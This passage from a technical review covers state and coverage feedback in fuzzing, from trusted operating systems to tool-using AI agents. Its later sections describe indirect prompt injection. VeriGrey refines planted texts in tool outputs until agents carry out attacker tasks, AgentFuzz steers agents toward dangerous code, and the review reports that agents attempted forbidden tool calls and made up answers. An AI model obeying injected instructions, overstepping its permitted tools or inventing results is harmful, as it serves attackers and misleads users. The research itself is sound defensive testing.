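Comparing those two versions also gives a better idea of how much state feedback helps find bugs. In a typical run, the full version found one more bug than the version without state feedback. Across all ten runs, it found 35 different bugs compared with 28. It found eight that neither Syzkaller nor the version without state feedback found, but missed at least one that the latter found.

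Those eight bugs are the best evidence for state feedback, because each needed a sequence of more than ten syscalls. One of them, CVE-2022-40760, involves a message authentication code, a short value that shows whether anyone has altered a message. The application must first set a key and initialise the operation. It can then crash mTower by calling the function that processes the message with too large a size.

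A second example in the paper is less convincing. Wang and colleagues describe CVE-2022-40759, a null-pointer crash, as hard for traditional fuzzing to trigger, but their results table shows that all four fuzzers, including Syzkaller, found it.

The number of states is also weak evidence, because the team counted states using the same variables that the full version tries to explore. By that measure, the version with whole structures did about as well as the one without state feedback. When the team instead counted every distinct value of the whole structures, the whole-structure version found more states than both Syzkaller and the version without state feedback, but it still averaged only 20 bugs per run. Many of its extra states differed only in values that didn't affect what mTower would do next.

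### Seventy bugs in three trusted OSes

The team then ran SyzTrust for 90 hours on each of three trusted OSes.

| Trusted OS | States reached | Branches covered | Different bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link TEE Air | 182,324 | 10,710 | 19 |
| mTower | 3,994 | 2,105 | 38 |
| TinyTEE | 2,908 | 1,072 | 13 |

Vendors had confirmed 28 of the 70 bugs when the paper came out. Ten of the 70, all in mTower, had received CVE identifiers (entries in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities). The reports on Link TEE Air were still unconfirmed.

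Most of the bugs come from missing checks on pointers or sizes. For example, one mTower function takes a list of attributes and the list's length. It sets aside memory for that many attributes without checking the length, so a large value makes it overwrite other memory. This bug, CVE-2022-35858, could let an attacker run code inside the trusted OS.

The total depends partly on the team's decision to count each affected function separately. Nearly half of the mTower bugs have almost the same description: a trusted application passes a malformed operation handle, and the function crashes when it tries to read it. Separate entries are useful to a developer who has to fix every function, but one missing safeguard may explain many of the entries.

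A stateful fuzzer also seems unnecessary for finding many of the bugs. On Link TEE Air, 12 of the 19 are crashes in basic functions that copy, compare or measure memory and text. A single call with a null pointer should trigger each one. The campaign is therefore better evidence that these systems lacked basic checks, and that SyzTrust can run on closed systems, than that tracking state was necessary to find the bugs.

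Link TEE Air also produced about 46 times as many states as mTower, but only half as many bugs. Wang and colleagues attribute its coverage to a larger, more complicated code base. Some of the states may also be false, since the inference was least precise on this system.

### How finely to define state

Later tests of AFLNet show that a definition of state can be too coarse or too fine. Meng and colleagues compared two versions of AFLNet on 12 network programs, with ten runs of 24 hours each. One version used only code coverage as feedback, and the other also used status codes. They measured the number of states by counting state transitions. Adding status codes increased this count by an average of 35.67 times, but average code coverage rose by only 0.01%.

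Two programs account for most of that increase. On OpenSSH, a server for secure remote logins, the count rose from about 94 to more than 30,000, while code coverage fell by 1.1%. DNSmasq, which looks up internet addresses, showed a similar pattern. For the other ten programs, the count rose by about 72% on average. DCMTK, which handles medical images, had a count of only three with either version, so the status codes provided almost no guidance for AFLNet.

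State feedback helped AFLNet more when it had no code coverage feedback. In a separate experiment, Meng and colleagues switched off code coverage feedback and compared using status codes alone with using no feedback at all. With status codes, AFLNet reached clearly higher code coverage on six of the 12 programs, and about the same coverage four to six times faster on two others. A tester who can't trace the target's code may therefore gain more from a rough measure of state than a tester who can.

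State feedback can also speed up code coverage when the chosen variables control access to code that is hard to reach. *Testing SSD Firmware with State Data-Aware Fuzzing* (2025) tested the software inside solid-state drives, which reclaim space from old data only after enough of it has built up. A fuzzer that tracked the relevant internal values triggered this process quickly. It covered all the code for reading and writing data after about 7.7 million commands, while AFL++ needed 23.4 million. A random fuzzer had covered only about 89% after more than 500 million. The state-aware fuzzer found slightly fewer bugs than AFL++, but the researchers stopped each run at full coverage, so it ran for only about a third as long.

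These results suggest that a fuzzer should treat two situations as different states only if the target would respond differently to some later input. The number of states a fuzzer finds is a poor guide to whether its definition of state meets this criterion. *APFuzz* also notes that existing studies define state inconsistently, so comparing state counts between fuzzers isn't very informative.

Two of the methods above provide more useful checks. StateAFL's calibration can show that a definition of state is too fine. If the same messages from the same starting point keep producing different states, the fuzzer is recording noise. Wang and colleagues manually checked whether a variable affects which code runs next. This can identify variables that don't belong in the definition, but not ones that are missing.

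Even a relevant variable can have too many values to treat each one as a separate state. A counter might matter only when it reaches zero or passes a limit, but a fuzzer that compares exact values would record a new state every time the counter changes. *Critical Variable State Aware Directed Greybox Fuzzing* addresses this by dividing a variable's values into ranges and adjusting the ranges as fuzzing proceeds. Agents raise a similar problem, because a model can word the arguments of a tool call in many ways that have the same effect.

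## What counts as a state in an agent that uses tools

Wang and colleagues could look for state variables in two known structures because most of the trusted OSes they tested followed a published standard. An agent's state is spread over four places, and much of it is ordinary prose.

When a user asks the restaurant booking agent to move a booking to Saturday, the agent's next tool calls can depend on what each of these places contains.

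| Place | Example | Form | How long it usually lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside systems | The restaurant has no free table on Saturday | Mostly named fields | Until someone changes it |
| Conversation context | The user mentioned two different bookings earlier | Free text with structured tool calls in it | Until the conversation ends |
| Persistent memory | A saved note shows that the user prefers lunch | Usually free text | From one conversation to the next |
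| The agent program's variables | The agent has one step left before its limit | Named variables | Until the run ends |

Outside systems are the databases, files and accounts that the tools read and change. In *When Fuzzing Becomes Agentic*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that tests that check only an agent's final result can miss unusual conditions in these systems, such as a rare combination of permissions. If the tester can read the database, fields such as a booking's date and status are the closest equivalent to a trusted OS's state variables. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026), which audits safety tests for agents, defines a test case as a user's instruction, the state of the environment and a sequence of tool calls with their arguments. Under this definition, the same booking instruction is a different test if the evening is fully booked.

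The conversation context is the only one of the four that reaches the model directly. The model's weights don't change during a run, so earlier steps affect its next answer only through the text the agent program sends with each request. Unlike Wang and colleagues, a tester who can read all of that text doesn't have to search for hidden state. But nothing marks the few words that will change the next tool call. Even a structured tool call may contain free text, such as the body of an email.

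Persistent memory holds notes that an agent keeps between conversations. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes one system that condenses records of earlier runs into reusable routines. An agent with such memory may handle the same request differently a week later, even if the conversation and the booking database are identical. A tester who reads only the context sees the notes that the agent program has retrieved, but not those still in storage.

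The agent program's variables include step counters, lists of pending calls and flags that record whether the user has approved an action. These variables have names and types, so a tester with the source code can monitor them as in any other program.

### What branch coverage of the agent program measures

Most agent programs call the model through a single function, so the same line runs whatever the answer is. Arithmetic on the model's weights determines which tool is used, and that arithmetic has no program branches to count. An agent that moves a booking to the wrong day can therefore cover the same branches as one that moves it to the right day.

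Developers can also cover many branches without running a model. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) studied the test suites of ten widely used open-source agents. All ten replaced the model with mocks, stand-ins that return prepared answers. Coverage from such tests shows how the program handles answers its developers thought of, but not which answers a real model gives.

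Branch coverage is still useful for testing the program itself. Xiong and colleagues traced which code depends on the model's output, either because it processes a value derived from that output or because such a value determines whether it runs. This code made up 22.35% of the lines in an average agent but 31.71% of the branches. Existing tests covered 41.18% of these branches on average. Coverage ranged from 6.73% in RD-Agent, which automates data-driven research, to 83.09% in Kimi Code, a coding agent. Kimi Code's developers had written reusable helpers that produce valid model answers and realistic sequences of exchanges.

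The researchers also planted small faults in the model-dependent code. The tests detected only 33.60% of them. For another 25.92%, the tests ran the altered code but did not detect the fault.

To see where the gaps were, the team sampled 700 conditions that control model-dependent branches. Existing tests never reached 49.86% of them, and exercised every outcome of only 25.57%. The results varied with the kind of value the condition checks:

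| What the condition checks | Share with every outcome tested |
|---|---|
| The name or arguments of a tool call | 43.42% |
| State accumulated in the agent's context | 21.71% |
| Feedback from earlier actions | 20.57% |
| Text generated by the model | 17.71% |

Tool calls follow a schema, so a developer can list the valid forms and vary them. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the other values are harder to test because they are open-ended or build up over many steps. When the team generated tests targeting model-dependent code, they found 122 bugs, 88 of them previously unknown. Better branch coverage can therefore help find faults in an agent program, though it is weak evidence about the model's choices.

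### Neuron coverage and the dispute over it

Some researchers have tried to measure coverage inside the model instead. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage for neural networks, which consist of many small units called neurons. Each neuron computes a number from the numbers it receives. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold *t* in at least one test:

Neuron coverage = (neurons whose highest output across all tests is above *t*) ÷ (all neurons)

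*DeepXplore* treated each neuron as part of the network's logic, much as a branch is part of a program's. It searched for inputs that activated new neurons and made similar networks disagree. It found thousands of errors in 15 models, which had 132,057 neurons in total. Because the search pursued both goals at once, the number of errors doesn't show how much activating new neurons contributed.

Two papers challenged the approach in 2019. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* argued that inputs which fool a network exist throughout the space these measures divide up, so a search aimed at such inputs will find them whether or not high coverage helps. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* compared coverage with two measures of how well image classifiers withstand small changes to their inputs. Neuron coverage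 had a weak negative correlation with one, between −0.16 and −0.29, and no significant correlation with the other.

Later measures were designed to capture more than whether a neuron passes a threshold. One, NLC, adds up how much neurons' outputs vary and how strongly they vary together. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that this measure can fall when a tester adds tests. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, even though the original tests are still in the suite.

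NLC's designers proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score. In this example, the score then stays at 100 if the larger outputs come first, but rises from 25 to 62.5 if the smaller ones come first. The same four tests therefore get different scores depending on their order. NLC also has no maximum, so it can't show what share of a network remains untested.

*LeCov* (2024) applied these ideas to language models, with coverage measures based on neurons, on the model's uncertainty and on attention, the mechanism that determines how much each word influences the processing of the others. Coverage rose when the starting inputs came from more categories, which suggests that the measures respond to variety in the inputs.

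Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested whether such measures also respond to errors. They evaluated seven measures on models ranging from Google's 2018 model BERT to a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama-2. For the classification tasks, they took 5,000 inputs that a model classified correctly and made two sets with small changes such as misspellings. The changes made the model give wrong answers in only one of the sets.

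Adding the inputs that caused errors increased coverage by only 0.32% more than adding the harmless ones, so most of the increase came from the inputs being new. Some coverage measures also had little room to increase. With a low threshold, ordinary inputs already activated every neuron in BERT.

The measures were better at assessing variety. They tracked how widely the inputs were spread in 26 of 33 configurations, and how evenly the inputs were divided between categories in 30 of 33. Using coverage to guide the search found slightly more inputs that fooled the model. The paper reports this gain as 4.56% in its abstract and 3.35% in its introduction.

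As of late 2026, activation-based coverage looks more useful for checking that a set of inputs is varied than for finding failures. *Less is Enough* (2026) uses coverage of a language model's internal features to build varied datasets. Ren and colleagues' largest model is small and old by current standards, so the results might differ for newer ones. But a tester can't calculate these measures for a commercial model whose provider keeps its activations private. The measures could also record detail that doesn't matter, like the SyzTrust version that treated every byte of two structures as state.

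### Counting tools, paths and states

Most measures designed for agents count things outside the model. According to Huo and colleagues, there is no widely accepted standard for when an agent has had enough testing, and development teams rely on their own judgement. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, proposes five measures as part of a system for checking whether an agent has become worse after a change:

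| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Tool coverage | Tools used ÷ tools available |
| Path coverage | Different paths observed ÷ estimated number of possible paths |
| State coverage | 1 − e^(−*n*/*λ*), where *n* is the number of states observed and *λ* is the number expected |
| Boundary coverage | Extreme argument values tested ÷ extreme argument values identified |
| Model coverage | Models tested ÷ models the agent is meant to support |

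Overall coverage is the geometric mean of the five measures, which is the fifth root of their product. A test suite that scores zero on any one measure therefore scores zero overall.

Tool coverage is the simplest measure. If an agent has ten tools and the tests use three, tool coverage is 0.3. A single trivial call counts a tool as covered, so Bhardwaj adds boundary coverage, which measures whether the tests also use extreme values, such as an empty list or a very long text.

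A path is the ordered list of actions and tools in a run. Nobody knows how many paths an open-ended agent could take, so Bhardwaj borrows a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't yet seen. If testers have observed *d* different paths, of which *f*₁ appeared exactly once and *f*₂ exactly twice, the estimated total is:

*d* + *f*₁² ÷ (2*f*₂)

Suppose the tests have produced 20 different paths, of which eight appeared once and four appeared twice. The estimated total is 20 + 64/8 = 28, so path coverage is about 71%. If the next run takes a new path, the estimate rises to 21 + 81/8, or about 31, and coverage falls to 67%. Bhardwaj acknowledges that path coverage can fall in this way. The fall makes the percentage awkward as a target, but unlike the fall in NLC, it has a reasonable interpretation, because a series of new paths suggests that many others remain unseen.

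For state coverage, Bhardwaj defines a state by three components:

- the agent's current position in its workflow;
- variables such as counters and tool outputs;
- a hash of the recent conversation.

The first two are mostly named values, and the third reduces free text to a single code. If that code is an ordinary hash, changing one word in the conversation creates a new state. The definition doesn't include outside systems or persistent memory separately, so a change in the booking database counts only once it appears in a tool's output or another tracked variable.

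Bhardwaj therefore groups the raw states into a limited number of abstract ones before counting them. The result depends on this grouping, which the formula doesn't determine, and on *λ*, which the tester estimates from experience with similar agents. If the tests reach 50 abstract states, coverage is 63% when *λ* is 50 but 22% when *λ* is 200. The percentages are useful for comparing two test suites for one agent under the same settings, but not for comparing agents whose testers made different choices.

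### Covering the links that developers declare

Some agent systems divide the work between several agents, each with its own tools. Their developers declare which agent may use which tool and which agents may hand work to each other. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, turn these declarations into a list of things to test, which they call obligations. There are four kinds:

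- the tests should reach every agent that the system can reach from its starting point;
- each agent should use every tool it may use;
- the tests should provoke an explicit response to every restriction on an agent's tools, such as a refusal or a blocked call;
- every declared handover between agents should take place.

Coverage for each kind of obligation is the share that at least one test fulfils. In one example system for airline customers, a triage agent passes requests to an agent that answers common questions or to one that changes seats. The system has three agents, two permitted links to tools, four restricted links and four handovers, for a total of 13 obligations.

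To test an obligation, a language model writes a user request that should trigger the link without naming the tool or agent. The testing program runs the request and checks the record of calls. If the link didn't appear, the language model revises the request, up to five attempts. In one system, an agent was supposed to hand Spanish-speaking users to a Spanish assistant. It answered the requests itself until the fourth one, which mentioned being connected with someone who could help in Spanish.

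Kahani and Bagherzadeh applied the method to ten systems with 403 obligations:

| Kind of obligation | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable agents | 49 | No separate result in the main experiment |
| Permitted tool links | 65 | Tests exercised 45 (69.2%) |
| Restricted tool links | 248 | Agents attempted 23 forbidden calls (9.3%) |
| Handovers | 41 | Tests exercised 31 (75.6%) |

The paper's abstract gives 54 of 75 permitted links and 36 of 48 handovers, but the results for the individual systems add up to the totals in the table instead. Most of the missed links were several handovers away from the starting agent, involved agents with overlapping roles, or were handovers that the test program couldn't call as tools.

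The result for restricted links is harder to interpret. The 23 forbidden calls are clear failures, but for the other 225 links, the experiment doesn't distinguish an agent that resisted the request from a request that never tested the restriction. Kahani and Bagherzadeh also ran each experiment only once, with simulated tools and a small model, GPT-4.1 mini.

These obligations give the tester a fixed list, but they take little account of state. One call covers a link, whatever happened earlier in the conversation. Covering a link also doesn't show that the agent used the tool well. When the researchers made a tool return malformed data, the agent sometimes made up a plausible answer, and the run still passed their check.

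### Turning written instructions into a list

Free text is easier to measure when it contains instructions. *Skill Coverage* (Tan, Huang and Sun, 2026) applies this idea to skills, reusable written instructions that an agent loads for a certain kind of task. A language model extracts each testable instruction and rewrites it as a condition and a required action, and people then check the results. For example, when the agent adds calculated values to a spreadsheet, it must use formulas.

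A run covers this instruction only if the agent adds calculated values, whether or not it completes its task. The run passes if the agent used formulas and fails if it calculated the values elsewhere and pasted them in.

Tan and colleagues applied the method to existing runs on SkillsBench, a benchmark for agents with skills. The runs covered only 38.66% to 45.51% of the instructions on average, depending on the agent and model. A language model judged coverage and agreed with human judges 88.58% of the time. The researchers then put more emphasis on the instructions that agents had broken in failed tasks. Agents completed 16.0% of those tasks on average, with up to three new attempts at each. The researchers reported no control group that retried the tasks with the original skills, so chance may explain some of the improvement.

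Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Coverage Adequacy*, measure coverage of written requirements by looking inside a model. Their method is for testing code generated by a language model, not for testing agents. It measures how unexpected a test is to a model given all the requirements, then measures again after increasing the model's attention to one requirement. The test counts as covering that requirement if it becomes sufficiently less unexpected. Tests guided by this measure revealed 49% and 57% of the faults on two benchmarks, compared with 18% and 24% for tests guided by code coverage.

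Both methods can identify untested instructions, but they don't cover the free text that accumulates while an agent works, such as tool results and a user's changing requests, because that text doesn't exist yet when the tester makes the list.

### State feedback in a chess program

State coverage and code coverage gave different results in a case study by Yin and colleagues. Their fuzzer, ASA-Fuzz, uses language-model agents to prepare and run tests, but the target was an ordinary chess program. The program came from a US government hacking competition and contained a planted bug that takes a series of legal moves to reach.

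The agents in ASA-Fuzz read the program's source code and chose the positions of the pieces as its state. They added code that prints the board as a string of 64 characters, one for each square. They also wrote mutations that follow the rules of chess, such as one that looks for legal knight moves on the current board. ASA-Fuzz then saved any input that produced a new state.

Yin and colleagues compared ASA-Fuzz with three other fuzzers. AFL++ is guided by code coverage, SGFuzz is the state-tracking fuzzer from *Stateful Greybox Fuzzing*, and Fuzz4All uses a language model to write inputs. Each ran for two hours from the same seven seeds.

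| Fuzzer | Different boards | Median number of moves that changed the board | Edges covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASA-Fuzz | More than 100,000 | About 25 | About 450 |
| AFL++ | Fewer than 1,000 | About 3 | About 470 |
| SGFuzz | Fewer than 1,000 | About 2 | No figure in the text |
| Fuzz4All | About 1,000 | About 7 | About 300 |

Edges are jumps from one block of code to another, and counting them measures code coverage much as counting branches does. AFL++ covered slightly more edges than ASA-Fuzz, but ASA-Fuzz reached 929 times as many boards. Yin and colleagues think that many of the edges AFL++ covered were in code that rejects invalid moves. A long game mostly reruns the same code on different boards, so code coverage does little to guide a fuzzer toward longer games.

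State feedback doesn't explain the whole difference. SGFuzz also tracked state, but it rarely got beyond the opening moves because most of its mutations broke the rules. ASA-Fuzz had both state feedback and mutations that produced legal moves, and the experiment didn't test them separately. The results cover boards, moves and edges, but don't show whether any fuzzer triggered the planted bug.

ASA-Fuzz may have explored fewer useful states than its count of boards suggests. The bug involves moving a white knight to a square just beyond the edge of the board. Pieces in this version of chess swap places instead of capturing each other, so both white knights stay in play and can occupy only 2,016 pairs of squares. A fuzzer that tracked only the white knights would have far fewer states to explore, but it might miss the moves that clear a path for them. Only someone who already suspected that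 the knights were involved in the bug would define a state this way.

ASA-Fuzz needed the source code to add its state reporting. A chessboard is also an unusually convenient state because, unlike an agent's conversation, it has a fixed size and a small set of pieces.

### How finely to divide tool calls

What counts as a state greatly affects how much there is to test. Suppose an agent has ten tools and can call them in any order, with repeats. The last column assumes that each tool also has ten meaningfully different sets of arguments.

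| What the tester counts | Without arguments | With ten sets of arguments per tool |
|---|---|---|
| Individual calls | 10 | 100 |
| Transitions from one call to the next | 10 × 10 = 100 | 10,000 |
| Sequences of five calls | 10⁵ = 100,000 | 10 billion |

Testing every sequence soon becomes too expensive. Bhardwaj ran 7,605 trials for $227, or about three cents each, so 100,000 runs would cost about $3,000. But Bhardwaj estimates that a complex run with a leading model costs $5 to $15, and 100,000 of those would cost $500,000 to $1.5 million. Even 100,000 runs wouldn't guarantee full coverage, because the model may repeat sequences.

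A trusted OS also has too many possible call sequences to test one by one. SyzTrust's 37 main templates allow about 69 million sequences of five calls, even before counting different arguments. SyzTrust can group these sequences by the values they leave in the state variables. An agent tester needs a similar way to group sequences, but much of the relevant information is in free text.

A fuzzer guided only by tool names can treat a faulty run and a correct one as the same, a problem that Yin and colleagues call state aliasing. *Who Tests the Testers?* gives the example of an agent that transfers money using an out-of-date account number. The agent may call the same tools in the same order as in a correct transfer, so that only the argument shows the mistake.

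Counting the exact text of every argument, on the other hand, would make "Saturday", "this Saturday" and the date itself three different calls, even though they may all lead to the same booking. A fuzzer that uses tool calls as feedback, as VeriGrey does, could then fill its collection of seeds with different wordings of the same action.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes a compromise. Testers use rules about safety, efficiency, the order of steps and changes of state to define classes of acceptable runs, then sample from each class. For the booking agent, one class might contain every run that finds a booking, checks for a free table and then changes the date, however the user words the request. The tester has to decide before sampling which differences matter, and the samples could miss a failure that depends on some other difference.

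## Whether feedback from tool calls finds more failures

A record of an agent's tool calls leaves out much of its state, but it is easy to collect. *VeriGrey* reports the most direct test so far of whether this record helps a fuzzer find failures. It introduces a grey-box fuzzer that favours tests with new patterns of tool calls, and compares the fuzzer's results with and without this feedback.

VeriGrey looks for one kind of failure, indirect prompt injection. An attacker hides instructions in material that one of the agent's tools will return, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. Developers can run VeriGrey on their own agent to find such weaknesses before an attacker does.

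### How VeriGrey chooses tests

The user's request stays the same throughout a fuzzing campaign, and only the planted text changes. VeriGrey starts with one seed text for each task an attacker might want done. It runs the agent with each seed and logs the tool calls. A language model then rewrites a seed, and VeriGrey runs the agent again.

If the agent carries out the planted task, VeriGrey records a vulnerability. If the agent doesn't, but makes a sequence of tool calls that no earlier test produced, VeriGrey saves the text as a new seed.

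VeriGrey also uses the log to set how many new versions it makes from a seed. It makes one if the seed reached a new tool, another if the seed produced a new transition between two tools and another if the seed produced a new sequence, for a maximum of three.

Suppose the restaurant booking agent has only ever called its search tool and then its change tool. If a test makes it search, send an email and then change the booking, all three things are new and the seed gets three versions. If a later test makes it search, send an email and stop, only the sequence is new and the seed gets one version.

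This example leaves out the arguments of tool calls. If VeriGrey compares those too, as the paper's description suggests, a reworded email would also count as new. The paper doesn't say how often a test did not count as new, so it is hard to tell how selective the rule was.

### AgentDojo as a test bed

The researchers tested VeriGrey on AgentDojo, a public benchmark that simulates office work, Slack messaging, travel booking and banking. Each setting comes with an agent, lists of user tasks and planted tasks, and places where a tester can insert text. Each planted task has its own hand-written check, so the fuzzer can recognise a failure without a crash.

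AgentDojo has 97 user tasks, and the researchers ran a separate campaign for each. A campaign ended when the agent had carried out every planted task at least once, or after 100 runs. Campaigns had an average of 8.7 planted tasks, so the limit allowed about 11 runs per planted task.

The score is the share of planted tasks that the agent carried out at least once. It measures how much a persistent tester can find, so a score of 70% doesn't mean that a single planted text works 70% of the time.

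The researchers wanted to compare VeriGrey with AgentVigil, an existing black-box fuzzer for agents, but its code wasn't public, so they built their own version. This version saves every test, rewrites each seed once and ignores the tool calls. It uses a language model to rewrite the planted texts but, unlike VeriGrey, doesn't adapt them to the user's task.

Each fuzzer ran on three models, for a total of 582 campaigns. The table shows the average share of planted tasks that the agent carried out.

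| Model | Black-box, all tasks | VeriGrey, all tasks | Gain in points | Black-box, hard tasks | VeriGrey, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7% | 70.7% | 33.0 | 11.3% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.8% | 47.4% | 10.6 | 11.9% | 17.5% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 67.6% | 81.7% | 14.1 | 32.0% | 54.6% |

VeriGrey did better on all three models, but it is hard to explain why the gains differ so much. In each campaign, the same model ran the agent and rewrote the planted texts, so the smaller gain on Gemini 2.5 Flash could mean that it resists injection better or that it writes less effective tests. Qwen-3 left less room for improvement because the black-box fuzzer already succeeded with every planted task in the Slack setting.

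These gains also don't measure the value of feedback alone, because VeriGrey uses feedback from tool calls and also adapts the planted texts to the user's task, while the black-box fuzzer does neither.

### Removing the feedback

The researchers removed each of the two in turn to separate their effects, and repeated all 97 campaigns with GPT-4.1. The table also includes the black-box fuzzer as a rough substitute for a version with neither.

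| Version | Easy tasks | Medium tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box fuzzer | 55.2% | 7.6% | 11.3% | 37.7% |
| Feedback, but no adapted texts | 60.2% | 10.1% | 13.4% | 44.0% |
| Adapted texts, but no feedback | 79.1% | 20.2% | 21.6% | 59.6% |
| Full VeriGrey | 88.1% | 30.1% | 43.3% | 70.7% |

Removing the feedback caused a loss of 11.1 points overall and 21.7 points on hard tasks. Removing the adaptation caused a larger loss, which the paper gives as 25.8 points, although the two rates it reports differ by 26.7 points.

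*AgentDojo* rates the planted tasks by how many steps they take, from one to twenty, and by how sensitive the action is. *VeriGrey* suggests that feedback helps most on hard tasks because it favours tests that lead to long, unusual sequences of calls. This would fit *ChainFuzzer*'s finding that most of the vulnerabilities it detected needed more than one tool.

In the table, feedback also seems to do little until the tests are good enough. On hard tasks, feedback alone added only 2.1 points to the black-box fuzzer's score and adapted texts alone added 10.3, but the two together added 32.0. This is probably because an agent that ignores a planted text makes its usual tool calls, so the log contains nothing new. Once the agent starts on the planted task, its calls show how far it got.

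SGFuzz had a similar problem in the chess experiment, where its state feedback was of little use without legal moves.

The 11.1-point gap is roughly 90 of about 840 pairs of user task and planted task. That seems too large to be chance, but the pairs aren't independent, because the same planted tasks recur in many campaigns. The researchers ran each campaign once and reported no margin of error.

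A more serious problem is that VeriGrey uses the log both to decide which seeds to keep and to guide how they are rewritten. It sets how often each seed is rewritten from the log, and also shows the log to the model that does the rewriting, so the model can correct what failed in the last attempt. The version without feedback seems to have lost both uses, so the 11.1 points may come partly from better-informed rewriting. A version that showed the log to the model but saved every test would separate the two effects.

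### Defences and working agents

The researchers also tested four defences on a random third of AgentDojo, again with GPT-4.1. The last column shows how often the agent completed the user's task without an attack.

| Defence | Black-box | VeriGrey | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | 69.7% | 85.0% |
| Repeat the user's request after each tool call | 17.4% | 65.2% | 86.5% |
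| Mark tool results as data | 36.4% | 67.6% | 81.0% |
| Stop the agent if a classifier detects an injection | 5.2% | 21.6% | 50.4% |
| Choose the permitted tools before the run | 12.8% | 17.4% | 81.7% |

VeriGrey's results suggest that repeating the user's request prevents very few failures, though a developer who used only the black-box fuzzer would conclude that it prevents more than half. The classifier works better than repeating the request, but it also stops many harmless runs. Choosing the tools in advance gave the best balance, probably because an agent can't carry out a planted task if it lacks the tools for it.

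These results show why the strength of a test matters when comparing defences. The researchers tested only the full version of VeriGrey here, so the results don't show how much of its strength came from feedback.

VeriGrey was also tested on two agents that people use for real work. On Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, VeriGrey succeeded with nine of ten planted tasks and the black-box fuzzer with six. Of the five hard tasks, VeriGrey succeeded with four and the black-box fuzzer with one. All ten tasks used the same user request, which was to fix one software bug and run a security scan.

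One of the hard tasks shows how feedback can help. The agent twice tried and failed to carry out the planted task, but each attempt used a new shell command, and a later test succeeded. A fuzzer that checked only for success would have treated those two attempts like any other failure.

Both fuzzers failed on only one task, which required the agent to install a missing program first. The agent never did. Feedback lets a fuzzer save a useful step after it happens, but doesn't produce the step in the first place.

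The study used its newest models in tests of OpenClaw, a personal assistant whose users share skills through a public registry. The researchers took ten skills that security scanners had flagged and gave VeriGrey up to 20 runs to find a harmful version of each. On each model, only one of the ten original skills caused harmful behaviour. After VeriGrey rewrote them, the number rose to ten with Kimi K2.5, nine with Claude Opus 4.6 and eight with GPT-5.2. The experiment had no black-box fuzzer and no version without feedback, so it shows that these models were still vulnerable to repeated attempts, but not that tool-call feedback helped find the failures.

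### AgentFuzz and the distance to dangerous code

VeriGrey explores in any direction that looks new. A year earlier, *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presented AgentFuzz, which instead targets functions in the agent program that run code, query a database or do something else dangerous with text from a user. If the program passes the model's output to such a function without checking it, a user may be able to take over the server.

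AgentFuzz first analyses the source code to find each dangerous function and the chain of calls leading to it. The names in that chain usually indicate what the tool does, so a language model can use them to write a request that should make the agent choose it. AgentFuzz runs the agent on this request, records which parts of the program run, and gives the request a score:

Score = 0.5 × *S* + 0.5 × *D* − *P*

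- *S* is a semantic score from 0 to 10. A language model compares the names of the functions that ran with the names in the target chain.
- *D* is 1 divided by the shortest distance, in steps through the code, from anything that ran to the dangerous function. It is zero if the analysis finds no path.
- *P* is a penalty for repetition. It grows by 0.2 each time AgentFuzz chooses the request and by 0.1 each time it chooses any request for the same chain.

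Suppose one request leads the agent to a closely related tool, with a semantic score of 8, but the analysis finds no path from there to the target. The request's overall score is 4. A second request, written for a different chain, has a semantic score of only 2 but gets within one step of the target, so its overall score is 1.5. If neither changes and no better request appears, AgentFuzz chooses the first request nine times before the penalty pushes its score below the second's.

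With these weights, semantics can contribute up to 5 points, while distance contributes at most 0.5 to a request that is still at least one step away. The missing paths make distance even less useful. Agent programs often choose which function to call at runtime, and static analysis can't follow those calls.

Liu and colleagues tested 20 widely used open-source applications with GPT-4o and found 34 serious vulnerabilities in 14 of them. They confirmed that all 34 were exploitable, and 23 have received CVE identifiers.

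The paper also reports 33 times the precision of LLMSmith, an earlier tool. LLMSmith only analyses code and produced 332 false alarms, so the difference in precision mainly shows the benefit of running the agent. LLMSmith also missed 16 of the vulnerabilities because its list of dangerous functions was too short.

The comparison between versions of AgentFuzz is more useful. It covers 35 known vulnerabilities, 34 of which the full version found.

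| Version | Vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|
| Full AgentFuzz | 34 |
| Chooses requests by distance alone | 27 |
| Chooses requests at random | 26 |
| Runs only the initial requests, without mutation | 25 |
| Starts from generic attack texts | 19 |

Well-written initial requests found 25 vulnerabilities without any feedback. Mutating requests chosen at random added one, and choosing them by distance, a traditional measure of progress through the code, added one more. The full version also uses a semantic score, which is a language model's judgement of what the agent had done, and it found another seven. As with VeriGrey, good tests account for much of the result, and feedback, especially the semantic score, makes further mutation worthwhile.

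The list of 35 consists almost entirely of vulnerabilities that AgentFuzz found, so it reveals little about what all the versions missed. To estimate this, the researchers manually checked 83 of the 794 calls to dangerous functions that AgentFuzz had not flagged, and found one vulnerable. That rate would mean about ten missed vulnerabilities among the 794, but the estimate is very rough because it rests on a single case.

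### When coverage and failures come apart

A third fuzzer, *FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026), gives less support to the idea that higher coverage leads to more failures. *FLARE* tested 16 small multi-agent applications. It varies the agents' models and settings and, where the program allows it, the order in which the agents act. It favours variations that produce new behaviour within an agent, including tool calls, or a new path from one agent to another.

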